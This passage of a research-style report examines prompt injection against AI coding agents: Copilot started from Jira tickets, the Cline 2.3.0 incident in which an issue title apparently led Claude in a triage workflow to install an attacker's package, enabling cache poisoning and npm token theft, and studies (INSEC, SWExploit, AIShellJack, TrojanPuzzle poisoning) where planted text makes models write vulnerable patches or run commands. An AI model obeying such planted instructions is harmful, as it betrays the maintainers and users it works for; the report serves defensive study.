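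An employee can also start Copilot by mentioning it in a comment. According to GitHub's documentation, a company can also set up a rule that starts it automatically, including whenever a ticket is created. If customers' emails become tickets in the same Jira project, a stranger's email could start Copilot before any employee has read it. The automatic start is optional, so the exposure depends on the company's rules.

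A ticket's text may also influence which repository Copilot works in. *Integrating Copilot cloud agent with Jira*, from GitHub, tells users to name the repository in the description or a comment, and an outsider might have written either. On GitHub itself, Copilot ignores comments from people who can't change the project's code. It is unclear how that rule carries over to Jira, where a commenter may have no GitHub account.

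The same page warns that Copilot copies the context it takes from Jira into the pull request, where everyone can see it if the repository is public. A colleague's confidential comment on a ticket could become public this way without any attack.

Atlassian's own Jira Coding Agent leaves more decisions to a person. *Generate code from a work item in Jira* describes how an employee starts the agent, selects the repository, can add further instructions and decides whether the agent should open a draft pull request. These steps give the employee a chance to read the ticket, though not necessarily any text hidden in it. Atlassian also stresses that agents in Jira respect a company's permissions. This helps against an agent that exceeds its user's rights, but the attacks described here used only rights the user already had.

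Cursor can fill the same role without a special connection between Jira and GitHub. In Zenity's test, the developer asks Cursor, whose main function is editing code, to deal with a ticket. Instead of asking for a secret, an attacker could ask for a harmful change alongside the repair, though Zenity didn't try this. The developer would have the altered code open but might not read every line.

None of the five firms demonstrated an attack that went from a ticket to a pull request. The nearest demonstration is by Trail of Bits, which used a GitHub issue to make the same Copilot agent put a backdoor in a pull request. A similar attack through Jira seems possible if the agent treats a Jira description much as it treats an issue, but it would be harder to prepare. Trail of Bits could study the code and choose a file that reviewers rarely read. An outsider who writes to a company's help desk usually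 can't see the company's code, and would have to leave the details to the agent or openly ask for a feature that contains a weakness.

Copilot can't merge its own pull requests, so a person still has to do it, and GitHub states that a company's existing review and approval rules apply. A reviewer may assume that the colleague who assigned the request has checked it, even if a stranger wrote the text. In companies that deploy every merged change automatically, that reviewer may be the last person who could stop a harmful change.

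## Attacks that took place: the Cline release and other incidents

On 17 February 2026, an unknown party published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which installed a second AI agent without users asking for it. Most people use Cline as an extension in an editor such as VS Code instead. The attack seems to have begun three weeks earlier, with text planted in the title of an issue. If so, planted text passed all four steps to a release, which it had not done in any of the researchers' demonstrations.

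Most of the evidence comes from two people. Adnan Khan, who writes as adnanthekhan, found the weakness and explained it in *Clinejection*. Rizwan (2026) gave Cline's own account in *Post-mortem* a week after the release.

### A triage agent with a shell

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that passed every new issue to Claude Code Action for a first response. According to Khan, the workflow ran Claude Opus 4.5 with tools for running shell commands, editing files and fetching web pages. The maintainers had set `allowed_non_write_users` to admit everyone, so anyone with a GitHub account could start Claude by filing an issue. Aikido had described this kind of set-up in PromptPwnd earlier that month.

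The workflow copied the issue's title, which everyone can see, into the prompt next to the maintainers' instructions, so an attacker didn't need hidden text.

The maintainers restricted the job's GitHub token so that it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code. The only secret the job could directly access was an Anthropic API key. Rizwan now considers the arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", but a maintainer looking at this job alone might reasonably have concluded that a stranger could do little worse than tamper with issues and use Claude at Cline's expense.

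### From the issue title to the publishing token

The title Khan tested imitated an error message and contained an instruction for Claude to install a helper program before continuing with the triage. The program's address appeared to belong to Cline's own repository but pointed to a version of the code that existed only in a fork. This was possible because GitHub also makes a fork's contents available under the original project's address. Packages for npm, the JavaScript registry, can contain a script that runs during installation. Claude received a request to install a package and had no chance to inspect the script before it ran. Khan reports that Claude followed the instruction in every attempt on his copy of the repository, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

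At this point an attacker would control a temporary machine that couldn't change Cline's code. From there, the attacker could reach the publishing workflow through the build cache, a route Worty and Madder later used in their attack on OpenAI's Codex repository. Any workflow that runs on a project's main branch can read and write that branch's cache, even if the workflow file never mentions caching. Cline's triage workflow shared its cache with the workflow that built and published a test version of Cline every night.

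Cache entries can't be overwritten, and the triage job's token had no permission to delete them. But GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a project's cache grows beyond 10 gigabytes. Since 20 November 2025 it has done this immediately rather than once a day. An attacker can therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub removes the genuine entries, and then store altered ones under the same names. Khan had already published a tool called Cacheract that automates this.

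The nightly workflow would then load the altered files instead of its usual packages and run the attacker's code. The workflow held tokens for npm, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, another store for editor extensions.

Cline used these tokens to publish nightly test versions, but they also worked for final releases. The two extension stores tie a token to a publisher, while the npm token was tied to a package. Cline used the same publisher and the same npm package for both kinds of release. The workflow for final releases didn't use the cache, which would have protected those releases if the nightly tokens had been unable to publish them. Cline also told Khan that a maintainer had to approve final releases, but that rule applied only to Cline's own workflow. Someone with the npm token could bypass it by publishing from another computer.

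### Thirty-nine days without a reply

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer a week later, messaged the chief executive on 18 January, and emailed again on 7 February, which got him a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It later told him that its slow response had been "unacceptable".

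By then someone else had used the flaw. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, used a security tool built on Claude Code to search GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and found a deleted issue, number 8904. An account called "glthub-actions", spelled with a lowercase L where "github" has an i, had filed it at 03:51 UTC on 28 January. The issue's title looked like a performance report and contained a request to install a helper program. Five minutes later the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". It opened and closed several more test issues up to 31 January, so the first attempt may not have achieved everything the attacker wanted.

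Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflow failed several times at a clean-up step that almost never fails, and the step printed no output. Khan recognised this as a sign of his own tool, Cacheract, which alters that step and can cause it to fail if the altered version doesn't work properly. He concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, possibly using Cacheract.

### The token that stayed active

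Cline began replacing its credentials on 9 February, the day Khan published. The maintainers replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but for npm they deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens. Rizwan explains that this page didn't show the exposed token.

The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He forwarded it to Cline. On 11 February Cline replied that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones were no longer valid. It had also compared the 41 versions published on npm during the period with the source code and found nothing wrong. That audit could show that nobody had misused the token yet, but not that the token no longer worked. Rizwan's post-mortem doesn't mention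 the email.

Someone used the token six days later. Cline then told Khan that he had been right and that it should have investigated his warning more carefully. It now confirms that a credential has been revoked by testing whether it still works or by matching its fingerprint, and no longer relies on a management page.

The failed replacement explains how an attacker could still publish on 17 February, but a similar attack could have happened without it. If the token was taken around the end of January, the attacker would have had a week or more to publish a harmful version before Cline tried to revoke anything.

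### What users received

Cline compared version 2.3.0 with the previous release, 2.2.3, and found that the main program was identical byte for byte. The attacker had changed only the file that describes the package, raising the version number and adding a script for npm to run after installation. The script installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's machine and can use its terminal and files.

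No code written by Claude reached Cline's users. If the reconstruction is right, Claude's part ended when it installed the attacker's package on the runner, and the rest of the attack used ordinary software and a stolen token. The case is therefore evidence about agents that can run commands in a pipeline, and has little bearing on whether planted text can make an assistant write vulnerable code.

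Krebs on Security (2026) quotes an account by the security company grith in which the attacker got the package into the nightly workflow and published it from there as an official update. The registry's data don't fit this. Likhith (2026) points out in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* that earlier versions came from Cline's pipeline through trusted publishing. In this system, npm accepts a release directly from a project's workflow and attaches an attestation, a signed record of the code and workflow run that produced the release. Version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary user account and had no attestation. Likhith's firm, StepSecurity, noticed the difference 14 minutes after publication.

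Cline had adopted a safer way to publish but left the old one available. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, notes that npm strongly recommends restricting the older tokens once a project has set up trusted publishing. Cline has since restricted them.

Cline released a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m. Pacific time. For just under eight hours before that, anyone installing Cline in the usual way would have received the unauthorised version, 2.3.0. A few minutes after releasing 2.4.0, Cline marked 2.3.0 as deprecated, which warns users but doesn't delete the package. Plate could still download it when he wrote his analysis.

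The security firms disagree about the harm. Likhith calls OpenClaw a dangerous payload because it can run a permanent background service with wide access to the machine. Plate, of Endor Labs, rates the impact as low because the script neither installed nor started that service. Plate's assessment fits the script better, since the script only installed the package. Likhith also mentions a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the script requested the latest version, which should have contained the fix.

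Bargury objects to the low severity rating in Cline's advisory. His objection is reasonable if the rating is meant to cover what the attacker could have done, because the attacker could have used the same token to deliver malware to everyone who installed the command-line program. If the attacker also took the extension tokens from the nightly workflow, malware could have reached far more people before 9 February, because Cline's extension had passed five million installations. Cline audited every release on its four distribution channels from 21 December to 17 February and found no other unauthorised version.

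### What is documented and what is inferred

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone planted an instruction in an issue title | Archived copy of issue 8904 | Documented |
| Claude carried it out on Cline's runner | Khan's tests on a copy of the repository | Inferred |
| The attacker poisoned the cache | Unusual failures of the nightly workflow | Inferred, with specific signs |
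| The attacker took the npm token from the nightly workflow | Later use of the token, and the anonymous email | Use documented, route inferred |
| Someone published version 2.3.0 with the token | npm's data and Cline's own account | Documented |

Rizwan writes that an attacker "could" have used the issue to get the token. The Hacker News reports that this happened, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says it "reportedly" did. The token might have leaked in some other way, but that seems unlikely. The planted issue, the nightly failures and the email came in the order one would expect from this attack, and the failures match a tool built for this kind of attack.

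Some published dates are wrong or too exact. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. But Cline had removed the triage workflow on the day of the disclosure, so the actor was using a token taken earlier. Bargury dates the theft of the credentials to the minute when the account filed issue 8904. If the token came from the nightly workflow, the attacker had to wait for the next scheduled run, about 22 hours later.

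Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Khan has said the attacker's account wasn't his, and GitHub no longer shows it. Bargury is highly confident that it belonged to a bug bounty hunter, someone who looks for flaws in return for rewards. In the two days before the attack on Cline, the same account had tried script injection through branch names on a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug bounty hunters. The harmless payload also suggests a demonstration, and Plate compares the release to a prank.

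This is a reasonable guess but no more than that, because a bounty hunter doesn't normally install software on strangers' computers to demonstrate a flaw.

No public evidence ties the account to the person who wrote the anonymous email or to the person who published version 2.3.0. Khan presumes that the publisher was also the person who exploited the flaw. The account holder, the email writer and the publisher may all be the same person.

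The attacker very likely learned of the flaw from Khan's own tests. Khan had tried his attack on a copy of Cline's repository, which he confirmed to Bargury "was public until recently", so anyone could read the test issues he filed there on 2 January. Some of them used the same invented name for the helper program that later appeared in issue 8904. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, Khan also concluded that the attacker had copied from his tests, and he stressed that he hadn't carried out overt tests on Cline's own repository. It is less certain how the attacker found the copy, but Bargury thinks they were watching Khan's public activity on GitHub.

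### How many machines were affected

The figure of about 4,000 comes from StepSecurity. Likhith gives it as the number of times the package was downloaded, but other writers soon reported it as a number of computers. An article by grith is headlined *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, and Lemmer-Webber (2026) also writes of 4,000 users' machines in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*.

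The number of downloads can be higher or lower than the number of computers affected. A pipeline that installs Cline on a new runner for every job adds a download each time, and security scanners and copies of the registry add more. But a company that keeps its own copy of a package can download it once and install it on many machines. The number of affected computers is probably below 4,000, but nobody has published a count.

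StepSecurity's download figure is plausible because it is close to normal traffic. Plate gives 418,545 downloads of Cline's package for the 30 days up to 17 February, or roughly 4,650 in an average eight hours. Much of that traffic may be automatic. Microsoft's security team provides separate evidence that some installations took place. According to The Hacker News, it saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

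### One completed chain

Chris Hughes of the security firm Zenity told The Hacker News that the risk from a single issue title "is no longer theoretical". The Cline case supports him, although the middle of the chain is inferred. Researchers had stopped their own attacks before any outside user received a changed program, partly for ethical reasons, which left open whether something in a real project would block such an attack. In the Cline case, a changed program did reach outside users.

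The Cline case doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, because nobody knows how many similar issues strangers have filed elsewhere or how many of them an agent ignored. Failed attempts rarely get a post-mortem. Successful ones may also go unnoticed. The attacker at Cline chose a conspicuous payload and published it in a way that StepSecurity's monitoring caught within minutes, but a quieter attacker might have kept the token or sold it.

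It is also hard to say how typical Cline was. The attack needed an agent that anyone could start, a shell, a cache shared with a publishing workflow, and a nightly token that worked for final releases. A project that lacked any one of these would have stopped this attack. But other projects may be open to attacks with fewer steps, as RyotaK's attack on Anthropic's repositories showed.

### Amazon Q and hackerbot-claw

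In July 2025, seven months before the Cline release, a planted prompt reached users inside the extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The prompt was part of the release, so the agents that might act on it were on users' machines. At Cline, by contrast, an agent in the pipeline read the planted text, and users later received an ordinary install script. Protecting a triage agent wouldn't prevent an attack like the one on Amazon Q, because the text enters through the product's own code. A reviewer who looks only for suspicious program code could also miss the prompt, since it is ordinary language.

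In the "hackerbot-claw" campaign of early 2026, the agent was on the attacking side. Lemmer-Webber places the campaign among the first major evidence that agents like OpenClaw were acting maliciously. Such an agent can look for any weakness in a workflow, including script injection, and may never encounter another model. Its attacks are evidence about injected instructions only where the target had its own agent that read what the attacker planted.

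Lemmer-Webber also sees the Cline release as a first hint of an AI worm, a program that uses agents to spread from one machine to the next. The release installed an agent, OpenClaw, on people's machines without their consent. But a worm would need that agent to attack other projects. The script in version 2.3.0 gave OpenClaw no instructions and, according to Plate's analysis, didn't start its background service.

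### A campaign that needed no model

Attackers can still reach pipelines by posting text, even when no AI system is involved. The security firm Radware found at least 83 posts to 61 repositories in a script-injection campaign, most made within 43 minutes on 1 September 2026.

Script injection works every time on a vulnerable workflow, so an attacker can prepare one post and quickly send it to many projects that share a mistake. The account that attacked Cline had to get Claude to follow its instructions, and it spent about four days opening and closing issues on a single repository, although it may have spent some of that time on the cache.

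Radware's figures count posts and the repositories that received them, and a post does no harm if the workflow handles its text safely. The figures still give a sense of scale that is missing for injected instructions, where the publicly known real attacks on pipelines are mostly single cases such as Cline's.

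## Experiments on whether planted text changes the code an assistant writes

In the Cline release, Claude apparently only installed a package. Planted text can also have a more direct effect, by making an assistant write insecure code that a developer accepts as ordinary work. NVIDIA's test showed one case in which Codex wrote code by following instructions in a planted file. Experiments measure how often such attempts work by repeating them over many programming tasks, with and without the planted text.

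Some of these experiments test completion tools, and others test repair agents, which read a bug report and write a patch (changes meant to fix the bug). Most of the experiments sort security flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list of the kinds of mistakes that make software vulnerable.

### How a comment elsewhere in a project reaches the prompt

A completion tool sends the model the code before the cursor and usually the code after it, and the model writes the code in between. The tool chooses which snippets to add from elsewhere.

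Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, examined what context seven coding assistants collect, partly by intercepting traffic between the assistants and their models. All seven took context from the file the developer was editing. Six also took it from other files in the project, and two, GitHub Copilot and Sourcegraph's Cody, took it from other projects as well. The assistants joined the snippets into one string without recording who had written them. None let the developer view, limit or log what it had gathered.

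Suppose a project keeps its database functions in one file, and a contributor has added a comment there. Later, a developer writes a search page in a different file. The coding assistant may select the database file as relevant and copy part of it, including the comment, into the prompt, even though the developer hasn't opened that file. Whether this happens depends on how the assistant chooses snippets, which Greshake and colleagues couldn't determine for Copilot in 2023. An outsider must also get the comment into the project, through a merged contribution or a third-party package.

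### Comments that make completions less secure

The most detailed test of a planted comment comes from *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion* (Jenko, Mündler and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents an attack called INSEC, which inserts a short comment on the line above the code the model has to complete.

The researchers began with a set of candidate comments. Some were instructions to use an insecure function, some were false hints that the program had already cleaned the user's input, and some were random. A program replaced random parts of each comment, measured how often the new version led to insecure code, kept the most effective ones and repeated the process. The finished comments were about five to ten tokens long, and most made no sense to a human reader. Developing one for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct cost at most $5.80.

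The test covered 16 kinds of weakness in five programming languages. Every task could be completed safely or unsafely, and the model completed each one 100 times. The researchers then checked the results with CodeQL, a program that scans code for known flaws. They checked a sample of 50 by hand and found that 98% of the flaws CodeQL reported were real.

The comment raised the share of GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's completions that were insecure from 22% to 73%. For the other models and Copilot, the share rose by roughly 50 percentage points. With the comment present, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot wrote working code on ordinary programming tasks almost as often as without it, so a developer would have had little reason to suspect anything. Comments developed on two small open models also raised GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct's rate, to 55% and 59%, so an attacker could do much of the preparation without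 access to the target.

Some comments needed no tuning. In one task, a plain comment recommending too short an encryption key made the model CodeLlama-7B write insecure code every time.

These rates would probably be lower for a comment that an outsider leaves in a project. In the experiment, a malicious editor plug-in adds the comment to every request, always directly above the unfinished line. The researchers tried six other positions and found that this one gave the best balance between insecure and working code. A comment in another file would be further from that line, and the tool might not include it in the request.

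The results are also dated, since the researchers tested Copilot as it was in June 2024 and other models of a similar age or older. Yang, Yao and colleagues proposed a related attack in *TPIA* (July 2024). It searches for a short sequence of tokens that makes a model write code of the attacker's choice at a chosen place.

### Renamed variables

Štorek and colleagues tested somewhat newer models in 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. Their attack reaches the model by the same route as a planted comment but contains no instruction. The attacker renames a variable or function in shared code, which doesn't change how the program works but can change what the model writes elsewhere.

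In a demonstration with Copilot, the researchers shortened the name of a setting from `USE_RAW_QUERIES` to `RAW_QUERIES`. When a developer then asked for a search feature, Copilot put the visitor's text straight into a database query, which allows SQL injection, although it had written a safe version with the old name. The attack worked in repeated sessions on Copilot versions 1.239 to 1.243, even when the setting was in another file. The researchers reported it to GitHub and believe this case has since been fixed.

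Effective names are hard to guess, so the researchers wrote a search program. It tries random renamings and records the model's confidence in its answer, measured as the average log probability of the tokens it writes. If no single renaming is enough, the program combines those that lowered confidence most. This works because renamings that each lower a model's confidence tend to lower it further when combined.

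In the main experiment, the researchers gave each model three existing functions as context and asked it to write a new one. An attack succeeded if the new function passed every test of its ordinary behaviour but failed at least one security test. The researchers counted only tasks that the model had solved correctly before the renaming. The attack succeeded on 50% of these tasks for GPT-4.1 and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, and the average across eight models was 52%. The set of tasks was small, so the figures for individual models are rough.

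The attack took much more effort than the success rates suggest, averaging more than 4,000 queries against either of those two models. The attacker also needs permission to change the project's code, and must predict what a colleague will write next and reproduce the context that the colleague's assistant will gather. The attack therefore suits a malicious insider, or someone who has taken over a contributor's account, more than a stranger filing a bug report. It still matters for defences against strangers, because a filter that removes comments or looks for planted instructions would find nothing to remove.

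### A comparison that passes every test

One case from that study shows why ordinary tests may miss the change. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 for a function that decides whether a website may redirect a visitor to another address. The function was supposed to accept `example.com` and its subdomains, such as `music.example.com`, and send the visitor to the home page if the address was anything else.

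GPT-4.1's first version of the code accepted an address if it was exactly `example.com` or ended in `.example.com`. The researchers then renamed a variable in an unrelated function that writes text to a temporary file. GPT-4.1's next version only checked whether the address ended in `example.com`, without requiring the dot before it.

| Address | Safe comparison | Unsafe comparison |
|---|---|---|
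| `music.example.com` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `example.com/service` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `blog.example.com/posts` | Accepts | Accepts |
| `another.com` | Rejects | Rejects |
| `attackerswebsiteexample.com` | Rejects | Accepts |

The first four addresses were examples in the function's description, and a programmer might well turn them into tests. Both versions pass all four. The last address belongs to someone else, who has registered a name that ends in the same letters as the trusted site's. An attacker could use it in a link that appears to lead to the trusted site but takes the visitor to a copy with a false login page.

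A test with the fifth address would expose the mistake, but someone has to think of the attack before writing that test, and programmers mostly test what a program should do for its intended users. Reading the code may not help much either, because the unsafe line looks reasonable and differs from the safe one by a missing dot. In the study's other two published cases, the model also left out a protection, such as a check for line breaks, so a reviewer would have to notice that it was missing.

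### Poisoned training data

Researchers tried to influence what models learn before they tried to influence finished models through prompts. Models learn to program from large collections of public code, so an attacker can publish files that will teach a model to write insecure code in a certain context if a vendor includes them in its training data. Schuster and colleagues demonstrated this on code completion tools in 2021.

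TrojanPuzzle, by Aghakhani and colleagues (2024), hides insecure example code in comments and other descriptive text, which security scanners tend to ignore, and leaves out the most suspicious part of that code. The training examples teach the model to copy a word from the surrounding text into its answer. Later, when a developer's code happens to contain the missing word in the right place, the model copies it and writes the insecure code in full.

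A planted comment affects a completion only while the tool includes it in the prompt, so deleting the comment ends the attack. A model trained on poisoned files retains the learned behavior after the files are deleted, and may produce it for any user whose code matches the trigger pattern. The vendor would have to retrain or replace the model to be sure of removing that behavior.

However, the attacker has to get the files into the training data before training begins, and can't easily check whether they will have any effect. Jenko and colleagues consider such attacks unrealistic against commercial services that are already running. They also note that the earlier experiments were narrow, since Schuster's work tested three kinds of weakness and TrojanPuzzle tested four, both in a single programming language. This route is slow and very uncertain for an outsider who wants to affect one project's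 next release.

### Bug reports that lead to vulnerable patches

An issue gives an outsider a much better way to plant instructions, because a repair agent receives the issue as its task. The agent therefore can't simply ignore requests from strangers.

Most experiments of this kind use SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from Python projects with tests that show whether a patch fixes the bug. Peng (2025), in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, introduced the term "functionally correct yet vulnerable" for patches that pass all the tests but contain a security flaw. The attack in the paper requires only one attempt and no knowledge of how the agent works. Against the agent OpenHands with GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded in 40.7% of cases for a type of flaw that exposes confidential information.

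Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, built a more elaborate attack called SWExploit. It rewrites a genuine issue in three stages:

1. A program traces the bug and looks for a function that the existing code already calls and that takes text as input.
2. A language model adds false details to the issue, such as an invented error message and an extra requirement, which suggest that this function needs another branch. The insecure code goes into that branch, and the program enters it only when it receives particular text.
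3. The program gives the issue to a repair agent, checks whether the patch contains the insecure code and calls it, and revises the wording up to ten times.

The project's tests never supply the special text, so they don't run the insecure branch. The original bug report stays largely intact, and the agent can still fix the bug.

The researchers tested this on 300 SWE-bench issues with 12 combinations of agent and model. Their headline figure, 0.91, is the highest share of correct patches that also contained the flaw, but it comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs. In the table, "Share of all issues" is the product of the two figures before it, which is the share of issues where the patch both fixed the bug and contained the flaw.

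| Agent and model | Bugs fixed under attack | Correct patches with the flaw | Share of all issues | Correct patches the researchers could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 91% | 10% | 73% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 48% | 78% | 37% | 53% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 45% | 87% | 39% | 45% |
| ExpeRepair, Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 48% | 75% | 36% | 42% |

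By this measure, the attack worked best on the stronger model, because a patch that fails its tests is of little use to an attacker. The researchers could exploit only some of the patches that contained the flaw, but they tried a limited set of inputs, so more of the patches may be exploitable.

*Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in September 2026. The researchers wrote five issues for each of 150 SWE-bench tasks, 750 in all, each asking for a different kind of flaw, such as running outside commands or protecting data with a weak method. One issue began as a genuine bug report about the astronomy package Astropy. The researchers added an invented error message and a request for a "resolver", a helper that runs whatever command is in an environment variable. The agent fixed the bug and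 added the helper.

The study reports three rates. If $N$ is the number of attempts, $F$ the number of patches that pass the tests, $I$ the number that contain and call the insecure code, and $S$ the number that do both, then

$$\text{fix rate} = \frac{F}{N}, \qquad \text{injection rate} = \frac{I}{N}, \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{S}{N}.$$

| Model | Fix rate, original issue | Fix rate, altered issue | Injection rate | Attack success rate |
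|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

GPT-5-Mini fixed more bugs when given the altered issues, possibly because they contained more detailed directions. So a maintainer who judged the agent by its test results would see an improvement.

These rates may overstate the risk for two reasons. The researchers kept an issue only if it had worked on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, so all 750 issues had already succeeded once. A real attacker could select issues the same way, but a first attempt would succeed less often. The researchers also assume that the attacker controls the environment variables the flaws depend on. Someone who can set these on another person's machine usually has considerable access already, so many of the patches might be less useful to an outsider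 than the success rate implies.

Trad and colleagues also reran SWExploit's approach on their three models, and it succeeded only 18.8% to 26.4% of the time. The drop is surprising because Chen and colleagues had found that their issues carried over well from one model to another. It may have happened because the models were newer or because the rerun didn't tune each issue to the agent. Trad and colleagues also had to reconstruct four of the five kinds of issue because the original study had released only one. Simin Chen and Baishakhi Ray worked on both studies, so rivalry between teams doesn't explain the disagreement.

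Attackers can also ask an agent to undo a security fix. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) describes a test of SWE-agent on copies of GitHub repositories. In 13 of 14 cases, a false bug report led the agent to bring back a vulnerability that the project had already fixed. Reports meant to add new attacker-controlled code succeeded in 10 of 14 cases. The overall result, 46 malicious outcomes from 51 reports, includes 13 reports that only wasted computing time or reviewers' effort. The group sizes also add up to 54 reports, not 51, which would lower the overall rate from 90% to 85%.

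### Insecure code without an attacker

Assistants write insecure code even when nobody is attacking them, so a count of vulnerable patches can't show the effect of an attack without a baseline. SusVibes, a set of 186 Python tasks covering 77 kinds of weakness, tests separately whether an agent's code works and whether it is secure. In a 2026 conference presentation, Zhao reported that the agent with the most working solutions solved 57% of the tasks but solved only 11.8% of them securely, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

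Newer models have improved more at making code work than at making it secure. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (October 2026) reports that the agent OpenCode with GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93.01% of the SusVibes tasks and the security tests on 28.49%. These tasks all involve security, so the rates would understate how well the agent does on an average bug fix.

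*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a typical example of this, in which nobody had planted anything. An agent's patch added a length check and renamed some variables. It looked like a repair but left in place the original call that ran a command through the shell.

Such flaws are difficult to count. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) ran several scanners on the patches that SWE-agent had written for ordinary SWE-bench issues. These produced 1,057 warnings, but only 54 remained after a majority vote among the scanners. Researchers who use a single scanner and no comparison group could easily mistake ordinary warnings for the effect of an attack.

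The main attack experiments avoid this mistake. Jenko and colleagues measured the same tasks with and without the comment, and Štorek and colleagues started from tasks that the model had solved safely. The two SWE-bench studies with full tables looked for a specific piece of planted code, which an agent would be unlikely to write by chance. These results are good evidence that planted text causes the change.

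It is less clear how much an attacker gains, since agents leave so many flaws in code even without planted text. The main advantage is probably that an attacker who has planted a flaw knows where it is and how to use it, and doesn't have to search the program for one.

### From a patch to a merge

All of these attacks stop at the second of the four steps to a release, where the assistant has written the insecure code but nobody has merged it into a real project. Chen and colleagues assume that the project merges patches automatically once they pass the tests, or that the reviewer is careless. Some projects do merge automatically, so a vulnerable patch could reach their main branch without anyone reading it. The study doesn't measure how many of these projects also let a repair agent work on issues filed by strangers.

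Elsewhere, a scanner or a person could stop the patch. In the experiments by Trad and colleagues, the scanner Semgrep flagged 31.6% to 39.6% of the vulnerable patches that had passed their tests, and the scanner Bandit flagged 10.4% to 13.2%. A careful maintainer might do better, because a helper that runs commands from an environment variable would look odd in a fix to an astronomy package. But the issue contains an explicit request for that helper, so a maintainer who has read it may think the feature is legitimate. A project may also leave the review to another agent, and Isbarov and colleagues tested whether planted text can make such an agent overlook a flaw.

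With completion tools, the developer sees each suggestion and can reject it. Jenko and colleagues cite an earlier user study as evidence that developers are likely to accept vulnerable suggestions, especially from a tool that usually works well. Their own experiment included no developers, so the 73% is a rate of insecure suggestions. The share of those suggestions that would end up in a finished program is unknown.

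## Experiments on whether agents carry out planted instructions

An agent with a shell can do damage without writing insecure code. Planted text may lead it to run a command, reveal a credential or leave a flaw out of a review. The results of experiments on such actions seem to conflict. In 2025, Cursor carried out up to 84% of the commands that researchers had planted in its rule files. In 2026, several models refused every instruction that another team had planted in a pull request.

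### Planted commands in a developer's editor

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, tested Cursor and GitHub Copilot with a program they named AIShellJack. They made 314 planted instructions from a public library of commands that security teams run to check whether their monitoring detects attacks. The instructions cover 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. These techniques include searching for passwords, creating user accounts and turning off security services.

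The researchers described each command in ordinary language and removed words such as "steal" that might have made the agent refuse. They put the description in a rule file, under a heading that made it a compulsory first step, and presented it as debugging. The rule files came from a popular public collection, so the test simulates a developer copying one that an attacker has altered. A script then opened a real project in the editor, asked the agent to refactor the code according to the rules, and recorded the commands the agent ran over the next three minutes. Both editors were set to run commands without asking for approval, so no developer had a chance to stop them.

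The study used a lenient standard, counting a test as a success if the agent's commands matched at least a fifth of the expected command, or any part of it that wasn't routine preparation such as creating a folder. Two researchers checked 339 of the 2,826 results by hand and found the automatic verdicts 99.1% accurate, but the agent had completed the whole action in only 89.6% of the successes. Counting only complete actions would lower the highest success rate to roughly 75%.

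The table gives the results for one of the five projects, a web search tool written in TypeScript.

| Editor and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Across the five projects, Cursor's automatic mode carried out planted instructions 66.9% to 84.1% of the time. Cursor chooses the model in this mode, so the highest rates can't be attributed to a particular model. The editor evidently matters too, since Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the instructions far more often in Cursor than in Copilot.

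One planted instruction was to overwrite the file that controls who can log in to the machine remotely, using the file's existing contents, supposedly to check that the agent could write to it. Four of the five combinations of assistant and model did so, and Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro ignored the instruction. A real attacker would have substituted their own key to gain remote access.

The wording of the planted text made a large difference. In a smaller test with 20 attacks on Cursor, 15 succeeded with the original wording and 17 without the mention of debugging. When the researchers kept that mention but removed the heading about a compulsory first step, none of the attacks succeeded. Changing the developer's own request had much less effect, with 15 to 19 attacks succeeding.

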